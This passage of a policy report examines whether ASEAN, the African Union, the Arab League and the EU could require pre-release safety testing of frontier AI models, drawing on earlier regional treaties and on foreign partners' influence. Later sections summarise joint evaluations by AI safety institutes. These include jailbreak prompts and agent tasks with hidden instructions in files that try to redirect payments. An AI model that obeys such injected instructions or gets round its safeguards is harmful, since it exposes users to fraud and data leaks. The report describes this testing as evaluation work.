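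The treaty needed fifteen ratifications, which took almost three years. The agency began operating in Kigali in October 2025. Health Policy Watch's *Thirty-nine of the AU’s 55 Member States Are Now Aligned* counts 33 states that have ratified, six that have only signed and sixteen that have done neither. In August 2026 AMATA (2026), an alliance that campaigns for the treaty, was still calling on all 55 to join.

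The agency cannot approve a medicine for sale. It gives a scientific opinion, and each national regulator decides whether to rely on it. In the EU, by contrast, a central approval is valid in every member state. Ismail and colleagues explain that African governments were worried about sovereignty, and that leaving them the final decision was critical to getting the treaty ratified.

The programme tested this arrangement before the agency opened. Manufacturers submitted 64 expressions of interest, from which the organisers selected 24 products and later dropped three for breaking the terms. Member states supplied 78 assessors and 72 inspectors, who reviewed the documents and carried out 24 factory inspections, some remotely, in countries including India, Egypt and the United States. By the end of October 2025, twelve products had received positive opinions and two had received negative ones.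 The other seven had to wait for the next phase. The successful reviews took between 194 and 208 days, within the 210-day target.

African specialists can evidently do demanding technical work together even when no regional body can approve anything. But the makers of the twelve products still needed permission from each country where they wanted to sell them.

It is harder to tell how many countries have changed their laws to use the agency. Ismail and colleagues report that 31 national regulators had enabling legislation or provisions by mid-2025. That figure may be too high, because it matches the number of states that had ratified by then, and the article also lists national legal harmonisation as an unsolved problem.

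Money and expertise are also scarce. The agency planned to start with 43 core staff and add 150 between 2026 and 2030. Its staff budget for eight months of 2025 was $7.57 million. Only nine national regulators had reached level 3 or higher on the World Health Organization's four-level scale, which indicates a stable, well-functioning system. ENA's *AMA Urges All 55 AU Member States to Ratify Treaty* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Darko asked for political support and financial contributions. The agency eventually plans to charge companies for reviews and inspections.

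### The Malabo Convention and the digital trade protocol

The African Union's convention on cyber security and personal data protection, known as the Malabo Convention, needed fifteen ratifications to enter into force, and getting them took nine years. It took effect on 8 June 2023, thirty days after Mauritania became the fifteenth state to ratify it, according to PrivacyTools' *Malabo Convention*.

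Under the convention, organisations must declare most uses of personal data to a national data protection authority before starting. They need its permission for some sensitive uses, such as processing biometric data. The authority can investigate and fine them. People also have the right not to be subject to important decisions made by a computer alone.

Another clause, in Article 29, comes close to requiring evaluations. States promise to adopt regulations under which vendors of information technology must have independent experts test their products for weaknesses, and must tell consumers what the experts find. The clause concerns ordinary security flaws, and vendors don't have to show the results to an authority. But a government that wanted to require outside testing of AI products could cite this binding African treaty in support. There is no clear public sign that any government has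 done so.

As with devices, ratification has been a poor guide to whether a country has a national law. Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa passed data protection laws without being among the first fifteen states to ratify the convention. Namibia was one of the fifteen but still had no general data protection law in 2023. Many African laws borrowed from European ones, which governments could do without the convention.

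The African Continental Free Trade Area, a trade agreement among African Union members, has a protocol on digital trade. UN Today called it a significant opportunity for AI governance while governments were still discussing it. The Union's leaders adopted the protocol in February 2024 and its eight annexes a year later. One annex covers emerging and advanced technologies, and the protocol encourages governments to develop frameworks for using these safely and responsibly. This resembles the cooperation that ASEAN's digital economy agreement probably provides for, and is much weaker than a duty to test. Another annex covers when a government may demand source code in the public interest. The protocol needs 22 ratifications to enter into force, and there is no clear public sign that it has done so.

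### Why some rules worked and others stalled

By adopting the EU's ready-made standard for cosmetics, ASEAN avoided years of argument. According to MBIE, this also produced a better result, because it would have been difficult to persuade poorer members to move from a weaker ASEAN standard to the EU's later. But a model to copy is not enough, as the Malabo Convention shows. Its drafters could draw on nearly twenty years of European data protection law, and the convention still took nine years to enter into force.

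Industry support accounts for much of the difference. The large cosmetics exporters already had to meet EU rules to sell in Europe, so adopting the same rules in Southeast Asia cost them little and spared them from having to comply with several national systems. Young and Chong (2012), in *Cosmetic Regulatory Harmonization in ASEAN*, argue that the companies earned regulators' trust by presenting a common position and contributing staff and expertise. This is an industry view, but MBIE also considers the partnership pivotal. No comparable group of companies needed the Malabo Convention. The convention also combined data protection with electronic commerce and cybercrime, so a government that disliked one part had to delay all three.

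The legal form also mattered. The ASEAN cosmetics agreement bound every member on signature, and GSO's board could adopt its rules without national ratification, whereas the African treaties had to be ratified country by country. The January 2008 deadline for the cosmetics directive helped too. Most ASEAN members missed it or had only begun by then, but all ten eventually adopted the directive.

MBIE cites research from Thailand which found that ASEAN countries with existing cosmetics rules had more trouble adopting ASEAN's cosmetics directive than countries with none, because they had to rewrite definitions and procedures. Countries without such rules could copy the text quickly but then lacked the people to inspect products. Outside help, including an EU programme that supported ASEAN's integration, partly made up for this shortage.

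Even ASEAN has repeated this success only a few times. ARISE Plus' *Standard and Conformance* counts just three product sectors in which ASEAN has tried to harmonise the whole regulatory system.

### Which of these conditions hold for AI models

AI has no equivalent of the lists of banned ingredients used for cosmetics. Two laboratories measuring whether a cream contains too much of a preservative should get the same answer, but two teams testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack may disagree because one wrote better prompts or gave the model better tools. The EU's Code of Practice lets each developer decide what level of risk to accept, so it does not set a common limit either.

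International standards bodies have published a standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, as they have for device manufacturers' quality systems. A regional body could fairly easily make certification compulsory. The certificate would be useful because it would show that a company has procedures for dealing with risks, but not that a particular model is safe.

A region could still use the safety reports that developers of the most capable models already write for the EU's AI Office. ASEAN, for example, could require developers to keep the same reports, with any updates, ready for its members' regulators. This would be the closest equivalent of the cosmetics file, and it would add little work for developers. But the region would be relying on European judgements about which dangers matter, and it would have to keep up as those judgements changed, which ASEAN did not always manage with the ingredient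 lists.

AI developers have less reason to ask for such a rule than cosmetics companies had. Cosmetics companies wanted to escape several conflicting systems, but most countries in Southeast Asia, Africa and the Arab world have no compulsory tests for frontier models. If developers do come to support a common rule, governments should be careful about copying the cosmetics committee, which must consult industry but has no express duty to consult consumer groups. A committee that depended on AI companies for expertise could easily adopt the tests those companies prefer.

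Most governments also have few AI laws to rewrite. If AI rules follow the same path as cosmetics rules, governments might agree on a common text fairly quickly and then struggle to enforce it.

Speed is a bigger problem, because AI developers replace their models within months. ASEAN took sixteen years to get from the industry's request to full adoption of the cosmetics rules, and Africa took as long to get from its harmonisation programme to a working medicines agency. Even the African pilot's reviews, which met their deadline, took more than half a year, by which time a developer might have released a new model.

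The device directive offers a partial solution. All members must agree in writing to change its main articles, but a committee of regulators can endorse changes to the technical annexes. An AI agreement could put the duty to test in the main text and the tests themselves in an annex. One reluctant government might still hold up the committee, but members would not have to ratify a new treaty each time testing methods improved.

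Notification is also faster than approval, because a company can start selling while regulators read its file. This is reasonable for face cream, since regulators can have unsold jars taken off the shelves. It is riskier for downloadable AI models, because nobody can recall the copies, so those models would have to be checked before release.

Under the Gulf system, customs officers can also stop a container of unmarked hair dryers at a port, but chatbots don't pass through customs. Regulators could instead borrow the device directive's rule that a licensed person in each country must take responsibility for the product. A developer that sells subscriptions to local companies would have reason to appoint such a person, but someone who posts a free model on a website would not.

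National authorities can sometimes enforce their own laws against internet companies without any regional rule. In 2024 Nigeria's consumer protection commission fined Meta $220 million, partly over its handling of users' data, and a tribunal upheld the fine in 2025. But Nigeria has more than 200 million people, and few other African countries have as much market leverage.

The older rules are easiest to extend to AI inside physical products. A toy with a chatbot already needs the Gulf mark because it is a toy, and GSO requires manufacturers to analyse all the risks that toys can cause. GSO could add tests of what the toy says to children about sex, self-harm or dangerous objects, in both Arabic and English. It would also need a rule for updates, since the manufacturer could replace the model over the internet after the toy passed.

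## How the United States, China, other partners and technology companies shape regional agendas

The African Union, ASEAN and the Arab League cannot fund all their AI plans and have few specialists to carry them out. Foreign governments and technology companies have offered advice, training, computing power and trade. Some of these partners also build or sell the models that an AI safety rule would restrict.

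A partner can change what a regional body adopts, for instance by persuading ministers to add a test to a guide. It can also give members money or equipment they could not otherwise afford, without changing the text. This support may still influence later rules, because a government that runs its schools on one company's model will find it expensive to suspend that model.

### Help with writing the rules

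UNESCO probably changed what the African Union adopted, because the strategy its staff helped draft recommends UNESCO's own Ethical Impact Assessment. Nearly all the Union's members had endorsed UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, so the idea didn't come entirely from outside. But UNESCO has no laboratory for testing frontier models. A partner with one might have suggested checking whether a model can help with biological weapons, a check the strategy leaves out.

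UNESCO may soon have less help to give, because the United States is due to leave at the end of December 2026 and will stop paying its share of the budget.

Technology companies may have influenced the details of ASEAN's first AI guide, but they probably didn't cause ASEAN to make it voluntary. Reuters reported in October 2023 that ASEAN had sent the draft to firms including Google, IBM and Meta for comment before publication. EU officials had toured Asia that year to persuade governments to follow the EU's example. A voluntary guide suited the companies better, but the draft was already voluntary when they received it, and much of it came from Singapore's existing framework.

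Companies have a larger role in ASEAN's work on cybersecurity. The US-ASEAN Business Council, which represents American companies, led the Cybersecurity Assessment Model project. The model assesses members' progress and makes recommendations. ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed it in January 2025 (ASEAN, 2026).

ASEAN governments will therefore accept an outside review of their performance, at least on cybersecurity. The Lowy Institute has proposed a review of members' progress on AI too. If the Business Council led the AI review as well, American companies would help judge the governments that regulate them. The companies might count a strict testing rule against a country.

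### Google's agreement with the African Union

The African Union Commission signed a memorandum of understanding with Google on 17 February 2026. African Union (2026) lists five priorities, including infrastructure, skills and "policy, governance, and responsible AI frameworks". Google also announced an AI training programme for African public officials and a plan to train three million students and teachers by 2030. It is offering free access to its AI products Gemini Pro and NotebookLM, which now work in African languages such as Amharic.

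The memorandum can't have changed the Continental AI Strategy, which ministers adopted nineteen months earlier. It could affect later texts, such as the unfinished common African position. The announcement includes no sums of money and no explanation of what Google will do about governance.

Google would be one of the first companies affected by an African rule on frontier models. Its staff can teach officials how such models work, which the Commission needs to know, but they have less reason to teach officials when to refuse a model. The Commission could reduce this problem by arranging similar courses with universities or a foreign AI safety institute.

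The Union says the agreement is meant to build Africa's "sovereign digital capacity", but free products may weaken it. If millions of pupils studied with Gemini and testers then found that it gave dangerous medical advice in Amharic, an education ministry that wanted to suspend it would have to find a replacement for all of them. The Union could have asked Google for safety test results in African languages in return for such a large audience, but there is no clear public sign that it did.

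China paid for the African Union's headquarters, which opened in 2012. In 2018 the French newspaper *Le Monde* reported that the building's computers had sent data to Shanghai every night for years. China denied this, and the Union's leaders dismissed the report. An African AI testing body would still be wise to control its own servers, because its files could include unpublished weaknesses in a company's model.

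There is little written evidence that foreign powers dictate the Union's AI policy. Turobov found few references to them in the 99 documents he studied. But drafters can adopt a partner's idea without naming the partner, so the finished texts may not show this influence.

### China's governance model and infrastructure

China offers other countries a set of principles as well as technology. President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. It stresses every state's equal right to develop AI and opposes exclusive groups that hold others back. It also supports risk-based testing and keeping AI under human control. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably to be based there.

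ASEAN Secretary-General Kao spoke at the same conference a year later. He praised China's leadership and said its initiative and ASEAN's early work were a strong foundation for closer coordination on standards and "cross-border data and safety norms". He also cited the American AI Action Plan and the EU's AI Act, and did not mention the proposed organisation. He wanted a coalition broader than the largest powers to shape AI governance.

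A polite speech to a host is weak evidence of the host's influence, and ASEAN had already adopted its AI guides by then. China's emphasis on sovereignty also matches ASEAN's older rule against interfering in members' affairs, so governments didn't need China to persuade them. This shared preference makes cooperation on AI safety comfortable, but it would make a regional testing system harder to establish, because governments would need to share awkward results and sometimes accept a neighbour's judgement.

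China can teach others about testing from its experience with its own compulsory security assessments. Malaysia asked in November 2026 for closer cooperation with China on safeguards, and that cooperation could cover these assessments.

China affects what digital infrastructure ASEAN members can afford. *Practical cooperation, digital ties chart China-ASEAN course for shared future* (2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua published by People's Daily Online, describes fibre-optic cables from China to Vietnam, Laos and Myanmar, and data centres that Chinese companies helped to build in Malaysia. One company, Runjian, has started more than 80 computing projects in the region. Southeast Asian firms can use models and computing power in the Chinese city of Nanning without building large centres of their own.

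This is useful to a small firm in Laos but creates a problem for a Lao regulator. The regulator could test the service from outside, as any customer can, but couldn't inspect computers in Nanning without China's cooperation. The same is true of American models that run in American data centres.

### What partners announced in Manila

In the days after signing the Digital Economy Framework Agreement, ASEAN's leaders met their main foreign partners in Manila. Several partners brought something on AI.

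| Partner | Result on AI, November 2026 | Strength of the commitment |
|---|---|---|
| China | Upgraded trade agreement with a digital economy chapter, in force from 1 December | Binding on governments, with no reported duty to test AI |
| Japan | AI Safety and Security Partnership | A promise to look for solutions together |
| South Korea | Proposed AI Companionship Initiative | A proposal |
| India | Responsible use of AI in disaster management | A joint political commitment |
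| United States | No clear public sign of a new AI agreement | None |

The Indian commitment is the narrowest. It covers risk assessment, early warning and coordination of disaster response, according to IANS's *India, ASEAN commit to ethical use of AI in disaster management* (2026). President Lee Jae Myung presented the South Korean proposal together with one on cultural industries, Yi reports in *Lee pledges to expand AI, cultural cooperation with ASEAN* (2026).

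Japan's partnership, which Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi announced on 17 November, is the only one with safety in its name. Ariesta's *Jepang dan ASEAN Luncurkan Kemitraan Keamanan AI* ("Japan and ASEAN launch AI security partnership", 2026) quotes her as saying that it would deal with new vulnerabilities from AI's rapid development, and that Japan wanted to explore solutions with ASEAN. EconoTimes' *Japan and ASEAN Adopt Economic Resilience Statement at Manila Summit* (2026) gives the same purpose.

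These are the only terms that are clearly public. Neither side has explained who will run the partnership, what it will cost or whether anyone will test a model. "Vulnerabilities" could mean dangerous behaviour by AI systems or flaws in ordinary software that attackers find with AI. The second meaning would make the partnership mainly a cybersecurity project.

AI was also a small part of the meeting. The meeting lasted about an hour and covered energy, minerals, the South China Sea and North Korea, according to 日本時事新聞's *日ASEAN首脳会議、「経済強靱性」の共同声明を採択 首相、南シナ海の威圧に「深刻な懸念」* (2026), a Japanese newspaper's account of the official summary. The leaders' joint statement was about economic resilience. ASEAN's leaders praised an older Japanese project, the AI Co-Creation Initiative, by name.

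### Japan's more detailed promises of January 2026

Ten months earlier, Japan had agreed on more specific work with ASEAN. According to Jiji Press' *Japan, ASEAN Agree to Cooperate on AI Development* (2026), Japan's communications minister, Yoshimasa Hayashi, proposed a joint statement on AI, which ministers adopted in Hanoi on 15 January. In the statement, the ASEAN–Japan Digital Ministers (2026) promise to work with ASEAN's AI governance group on testing, safety benchmarks and evaluation methods. They also name an ASEAN Programme on AI Governance and Safety Testing, and a partnership programme to train people for the AI Safety Network.

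The ministers also want to map the Hiroshima Process code of conduct onto ASEAN's guide on generative AI. The G7, a group of rich democracies, adopted this voluntary code in 2023 under Japan's chairmanship. Under the code, companies should test advanced models before release for dangers such as help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, attacks on computer networks, and models that copy themselves.

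To map one text onto the other, officials would match each recommendation in the code with the closest one in ASEAN's guide. A developer that already follows the code could then show ASEAN governments which parts of the guide it meets. Officials would also see where the guide has no equivalent. If they filled those gaps with the code's list of dangers, Japan would have changed ASEAN's advice in a way that matters for frontier models. Both texts would still be voluntary, and ASEAN has not clearly made such a change yet.

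Japan can also supply people who know how to test AI systems. It has had an AI safety institute since 2024, while most ASEAN members have none. The Co-Creation Initiative includes help with AI strategies and legislation, according to the Japanese foreign ministry's *ASEAN-Japan Co-Creation Initiative for Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. A government with few lawyers who understand AI could use this help to write a testing law.

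Japan has commercial reasons for its offer. The English summary of the initiative presents it as a way to solve social and economic problems. The Japanese version, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *日ASEAN・AI共創イニシアティブ* (2025), adds that Japan wants to create new markets, help Japanese companies expand abroad and bring ASEAN's growth into the Japanese economy. The safety work can still be useful, and a Japanese company that already follows the Hiroshima code might even welcome an ASEAN rule based on it, since its competitors would then have to do the same. But ASEAN officials should expect Japanese advisers to prefer rules that Japanese companies can meet easily.

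### The American offer

American officials have mostly encouraged Southeast Asia to use American AI. Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg hosted the first meeting of ASEAN and US AI ministers in Singapore on 20 May 2026, which senior representatives of American industry also attended, according to VietnamPlus' *US, ASEAN hold first ministerial meeting on artificial intelligence* (2026). VOV World's *US, ASEAN hold first ministry-level conference on AI* reports that participants discussed how the US AI Exports Program could help ASEAN members develop AI policy.

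President Trump created that programme in July 2025 to sell complete packages of American chips, models and software. Export officials can explain how the products work, but they are an odd choice of adviser on AI policy because a rule that delayed the release of an American model would make their main job harder.

Helberg has also argued against building a full national AI industry, from chips to frontier models, in the name of digital sovereignty. GovInsider's *Greater collaboration required to realise the full potential of technology* reports his view that this would waste limited resources, and that countries could instead build on American and allied platforms as a common base.

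Helberg has a point about cost, since no ASEAN government could easily pay to train a model that competes with the best American ones. Singapore's digital minister has made a similar argument. The common base is a safety problem only if a government can't inspect it or switch to another. A country that accepted his advice could ask for a contract that lets it do both.

Meanwhile, the United States has cut some of the training that would help governments write such contracts. According to *Codeveloping the Model*, from the National Bureau of Asian Research (NBR), a US institute, the programmes the Trump administration ended included a digital policy project in the Philippines that involved work on AI, and a joint programme with Singapore that had run courses for Southeast Asian officials since 2012. The administration kept the ASEAN-U.S. Partnership Program, the only one left that focuses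 on ASEAN as a whole. The cuts reduced the support available to ASEAN's members but didn't change any ASEAN text.

### Conditions on trade and chips

The United States has changed other countries' rules more directly when it controlled something they needed. In July 2025, Washington was considering limits on AI chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand because it suspected that some chips were reaching China. Malaysia then began requiring permits to export high-performance American AI chips. ASEAN has never adopted a binding AI rule this quickly. But Malaysia's rule controls where chips go and doesn't regulate how models behave.

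Malaysia's trade agreement with the United States could affect model testing. The two countries signed it in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025, the same day ASEAN's leaders adopted the AI Safety Network's founding declaration there. Malaysia agreed not to require American companies to transfer or provide access to technology, source code or other proprietary knowledge as a condition of doing business. It also agreed to consult the United States before making a digital trade agreement with another country that would endanger essential American interests.

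The usual protection for source code leaves regulators free to test the running model, but the Malaysian agreement's ban on demanding technology is broader. An American developer could argue that a model with its safeguards switched off is also "technology", and that Malaysia therefore can't demand access to it before release. Malaysia would be less open to this argument if it let the company run the tests and report the results, but officials would then depend on the company's honesty.

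The agreement's future has been in doubt since February 2026, when the US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs that had given Malaysia a reason to sign. Other countries have made similar deals, including Cambodia, which signed one on the same day as Malaysia.

Chips are the main source of American influence in the Gulf. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed Humain in Saudi Arabia and G42 in the UAE to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, G42 had agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems.

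These conditions have probably changed the behaviour of Gulf companies more than the Arab Charter has, because a company that breaks them could lose its next shipment of chips. They are meant to protect American technology from China, but they could also help with safety, since a government that has to account for its most powerful chips will know who can train a large model on its territory. The EU's computing threshold depends on the same kind of information.

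Washington also leads Pax Silica, a coalition that aims to secure the supply of minerals, chips, energy and data centres for AI. Singapore was the only ASEAN member among the first signatories in December 2025. Qatar and the UAE joined a month later. The coalition does not require its members to test models, but it gives them a reason to keep their AI policies close to Washington's, which their non-member neighbours lack.

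### How deals with single members can weaken a common position

Suppose ASEAN's digital ministers discussed a rule that developers must give regulators access to frontier models before release. Vietnam might support it. Malaysia would first have to decide whether the rule conflicted with its trade agreement with the United States, and might ask for an exception for American companies. Since American companies make many of the leading models, that exception would defeat much of the rule's purpose. ASEAN decides by consensus, so the other members could not adopt the rule without Malaysia's agreement.

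In May 2025 ASEAN's leaders agreed that members' separate trade deals with Washington should not harm one another's economies, according to Anwar Ibrahim, the Malaysian prime minister. The agreement had no enforcement mechanism. Members could make a similar promise on AI and add a practical step, such as showing one another the AI and source code clauses of a draft deal before signing.

The Arab League has less of a common position to lose. Saudi Arabia and the UAE negotiated for their chips separately, and the League took no part. If it later proposed a testing rule, the two members with the most computing power would already have obligations to the United States that the other twenty didn't share. Those two might resist a second set of inspections, or they might accept the rule easily because they were already keeping the records it required.

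Deals with individual members can also help a region. Japan and Cambodia signed an agreement in January 2026 to develop a Khmer language model, according to VietnamPlus' *ASEAN, Japan envision joint AI development*, a summary of an article on the Singaporean website Fulcrum. Cambodia probably couldn't have built one alone. The project should give the country more people who understand how models work, and they could later test foreign models in Khmer for all of ASEAN.

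### The EU's offers to Africa and the Arab states

The EU has mostly offered money for infrastructure and left its AI Act as an example for others to copy if they choose. In 2022 it promised Africa €150 billion of investment, partly for digital networks. It also supports Medusa, an undersea cable between southern Europe and North Africa. Neither offer requires a country to adopt European AI rules. Much of the cooperation on AI with Arab countries is between individual governments, such as the joint centre that Italy and Egypt agreed to open.

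Europe has influenced African rules more by example than by funding, as with data protection laws. AI rules could spread the same way, but a government can copy the AI Act much more easily than it can build an equivalent of the AI Office. Training African or Arab officials inside the AI Office would therefore do more for safety than funding another data cable.

### Dealing with several powers at once

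Regional organisations also help shape their own agendas. At ministerial meetings in Manila in July 2026, ASEAN met eleven partners in turn, including China, Russia, the EU and the United States. The chair's statement (ASEAN, 2026) stresses the group's unity and its "Centrality", the idea that ASEAN should lead its own dealings with outside powers. Since no single partner pays for all its AI work, ASEAN can refuse one offer and still have others.

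The Fulcrum article supports this strategy with reservations. It presents cooperation with Japan as a buffer against the rivalry between the United States and China and a way to depend less on foreign models. It also calls such arrangements pragmatic but "suboptimal", and says they may protect the region only temporarily. They can't fully replace American and Chinese technology.

The Gulf states have less freedom than their wealth suggests. They have many suppliers for most things, but the best AI chips come from American companies, and the US government can require buyers to keep Chinese equipment away from those chips. The African Union can turn to UNESCO, Google, China and the EU, but it is in a weaker position to refuse any of them because donors already pay for most of its budget.

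Having many partners also creates work. ASEAN's governance group is supposed to compare its guide with the Hiroshima code, while its members discuss safeguards with China and AI policy with American export officials. A small staff could spend most of its time on these meetings, and it might avoid any firm rule that would upset a partner.

For AI safety, the main benefit of having several partners is access to expertise. At least five of ASEAN's eleven partners, including Britain, Japan and South Korea, have a public body that tests advanced models. ASEAN could ask two of them to evaluate the same model and compare the results, which would make it harder for one partner's commercial interests to decide the outcome. It could also ask each to train testers for member states that have none.

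Partners have so far competed mainly on infrastructure, training and market access, perhaps because those are what most governments ask for. When a company wants its model in a region's schools or ministries, a regional body could ask for early access for independent testers in return. The African Union had the chance to ask for this with Google in February 2026, and ASEAN's members will have it each time they buy an American or Chinese system.

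## Could these bodies require testing before an AI model is released?

Suppose a region bars anyone from offering a frontier model there until its developer has given a public authority a safety test report. The report must show whether the model can help someone build a biological weapon or attack computer networks, whether it tries to escape human control, and whether its safeguards work in the region's main languages. The authority then has a month to check that the tests were adequate.

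A pre-release testing rule would be both an evaluation requirement and a deployment requirement. It would be milder than the approval a new medicine needs, because the developer would only have to report what it found. A developer that found a serious danger could still release the model unless the regional organisation also set a limit on acceptable risk.

### How each body would adopt the rule

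The EU already comes close to requiring testing before release. The AI Act requires developers of the riskiest models to test them, and developers that signed the Code of Practice normally send the AI Office a report by the time they release a model. The EU would probably have to amend the Act to make release depend on the report, and no single government could veto the amendment.

ASEAN would need all eleven members to accept a treaty and then pass their own laws. Vietnam could add the report to the assessment it already requires for high-risk systems, while Laos would have to create a requirement from scratch. The African Union could order its members to adopt the rule if 37 of its 55 states voted for it, but developers would have to submit the report only in countries that then passed their own laws. The Arab League could also pass a resolution by a two-thirds vote, though it might not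 bind the states that voted against it.

The requirement would leave gaps if only some countries adopted it. For example, if Kenya required the report and Uganda did not, a developer could launch in Uganda, and Kenyans could buy access from a Ugandan reseller.

Even a regulator with two employees can see that a company is selling a new chatbot without having filed a testing report. Judging whether a report is any good is much harder, because a developer could spend one afternoon testing the model with weak prompts and truthfully write that it found no danger. Enforcement therefore depends heavily on the regulator's technical capacity.

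| Condition | EU | ASEAN | African Union | Arab League |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Strong: binds companies directly | Possible by treaty, if all members agree | Can bind states by vote, but not companies | Unclear whether a vote binds the losing states |
| Technical capacity | Good, but short of staff | Good in Singapore, weak in most members | A small institute in Kenya and scattered research groups | Computing power and model builders in the Gulf |
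| Access to models | A legal right, used mainly after release | No regional right | No regional right | None through the League; Gulf states could bargain for it |
| Market leverage | Strong | Considerable if members act together | Many users, but little profit from most | Considerable in the Gulf, weak elsewhere |
| Enforcement | Fines and recalls, so far unused | National regulators only | Sanctions on states; few AI regulators | National regulators only |
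| Could it require the report? | Yes, with a small change in the law | Only after a treaty and national laws | Only where members legislate | Only where members legislate |

### Who could run or check the tests

Ten public bodies that test AI models belong to an international network of AI safety institutes. They come from Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Kenya is the only African member, Singapore is the only member from ASEAN, and no Arab League country belongs.

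The network has published three joint testing exercises. It ran a pilot in November 2024, tested models in ten languages in early 2025, and tested AI agents that July. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined what each member did in them. Singapore helped lead all three and ran models itself. It could plausibly check a developer's report for the rest of ASEAN if its government paid for the work or the other ASEAN members shared the cost.

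The EU's AI Office also has practical experience with testing. It was one of three members that ran the tests of agents' hacking abilities, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

Kenya's role grew between exercises. In the language exercise, its staff marked and analysed answers in Swahili. In the agent exercise, they also wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, based on dangers that Kenyans face. But Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model in either exercise. Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own system and used its own scoring method. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years, but there is no public record of it having its own computing power.

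Kenya may still have the skill. The published reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's, and members may have agreed to specialise. Canada, a much richer country, also has no recorded role in running models. But under the example rule, an African authority would need to repeat a developer's test when it doubted the result, and it couldn't do that if another country controlled the only equipment.

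### What the language exercise found

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the early 2025 exercise, in which the institutes began with 699 English prompts. Most were attempts to obtain something harmful, such as help with a crime or private information about a person, and others were innocent questions included for comparison. The largest group was 251 "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Members translated the prompts into nine other languages, though for some languages they translated only part of the set.

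Singapore ran the prompts on two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Another AI model marked each answer as acceptable or not, then people who spoke the language marked it again, and the human mark counted where the two disagreed.

On average, people accepted 85% of one model's answers and 74% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English, and jailbreaks got past them most often. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models dealt safely with only about half of the jailbreaks. On privacy, though, both models did worse in English than in their best other language.

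The automatic marker made too many mistakes to use alone. Its verdicts differed from those of human markers on 19% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones, most often because a model gave a warning and then helped anyway. For instance, one prompt asked whether the user could run a DNA test on a lock of another person's hair. The model explained what the test would need and advised consulting a lawyer. The automatic marker accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human marker rejected it because it still encouraged the user to go ahead.

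Translation caused problems too. A prompt about the poems of T. S. Eliot was meant to test whether a model would help someone infringe copyright, but the Canadian team pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada. A region that copied foreign tests word for word could penalise models for answers that are legal there.

The institutes mostly ran each test once, used two models and had few human markers, so the percentages are only rough. They ran the exercise mainly to improve their methods and did not give either model a pass or fail.

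### What the agent exercise tested

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes tested agents that could open files or send money. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cyberattacks.

Singapore's part of the testing had 158 tasks, half on fraud and half on leaks. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks. The agents used imitation tools, so an agent that agreed to transfer stolen money would not move any. This made the tests safer but less realistic.

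Some tasks were openly criminal, and an agent passed by refusing. Others were harmless requests with a trap, such as a request to read a file containing a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent passed if it ignored the hidden instruction or refused to follow it. It failed if it refused the request itself, because an agent that refuses everything would be safe but useless.

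According to Adan and colleagues, automatic marking was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. No Indian institute took part, so the people most likely to notice the mistakes had little control over how the marking worked.

Neither exercise tested whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. These methods would cover only part of the report in the example, and the rest would need biologists, secure laboratories and much closer access to the model.

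### What access developers grant

The institutes could download the models for the language exercise without permission, but the developer of a closed model decides who may test it and how. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US institute access to major new models before release, and the American and British institutes tested models from both companies in advance. The agreements were voluntary, and no African, Arab or ASEAN regional body is publicly known to have a similar one.

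Adan and colleagues also studied twelve African projects that evaluated AI between 2022 and 2025. None reported having access to a model before its release or to the inner workings of a closed model. Several relied on free, time-limited credits from technology companies. A team that depends on such credits can publish a critical result, but it may then worry about getting more credits, and it can't be sure it will be able to test the next version.

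Lack of money for computers was not always the main obstacle to testing. Researchers from Barcelona needed only one ordinary graphics card to test software that reads pregnancy scans, using scans from five African countries. African doctors supplied the images, but people outside Africa designed the study and analysed the results. Adan and colleagues conclude that more computing power alone would not make African testers independent. The testers would also need to choose what to test, run the tests themselves, publish the results and repeat the work when the model changed.

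A regional rule could provide some of this by requiring developers to give a named authority access to a model for as long as it is on sale. The authority could ask for access to the running model but not its source code, which would avoid most of the problems with trade agreements.

### When a developer would comply

A developer that does not want to write the report can leave the region. It will comply if the profit it would lose by leaving is greater than the cost of complying. Suppose it expects to earn a profit P in the region over a model's commercial life. Waiting for the authority's check uses up a share d of that life, and preparing the report costs F. The developer complies if:

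P × (1 − d) > F

In a hypothetical case, a model sells for twelve months before a newer one replaces it. Each of ten countries would bring the developer $1.2 million in profit over that time. A full report costs $5 million, and adapting one already written for the EU costs $0.5 million.

| Rule (illustrative figures) | Profit lost by leaving | Cost of the report | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
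| One country wants its own report and checks it in one month | $1.1 million | $5 million | Leaves |
| Ten countries share one report and check it in one month | $11 million | $5 million | Complies |
| Ten countries share one report and check it in eight months | $4 million | $5 million | Leaves |
| One country accepts the EU report and checks it in one month | $1.1 million | $0.5 million | Complies |

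Acting together helps only if the ten countries accept the same report. If each demanded a separate one, the developer would face the situation in the first row ten times and leave all ten countries. Speed also matters, because a review of almost seven months, like those in the African medicines programme, would use up more than half of this model's life.

The last row matters most for poor countries, because a small market can obtain a report if it makes the report cheap enough.

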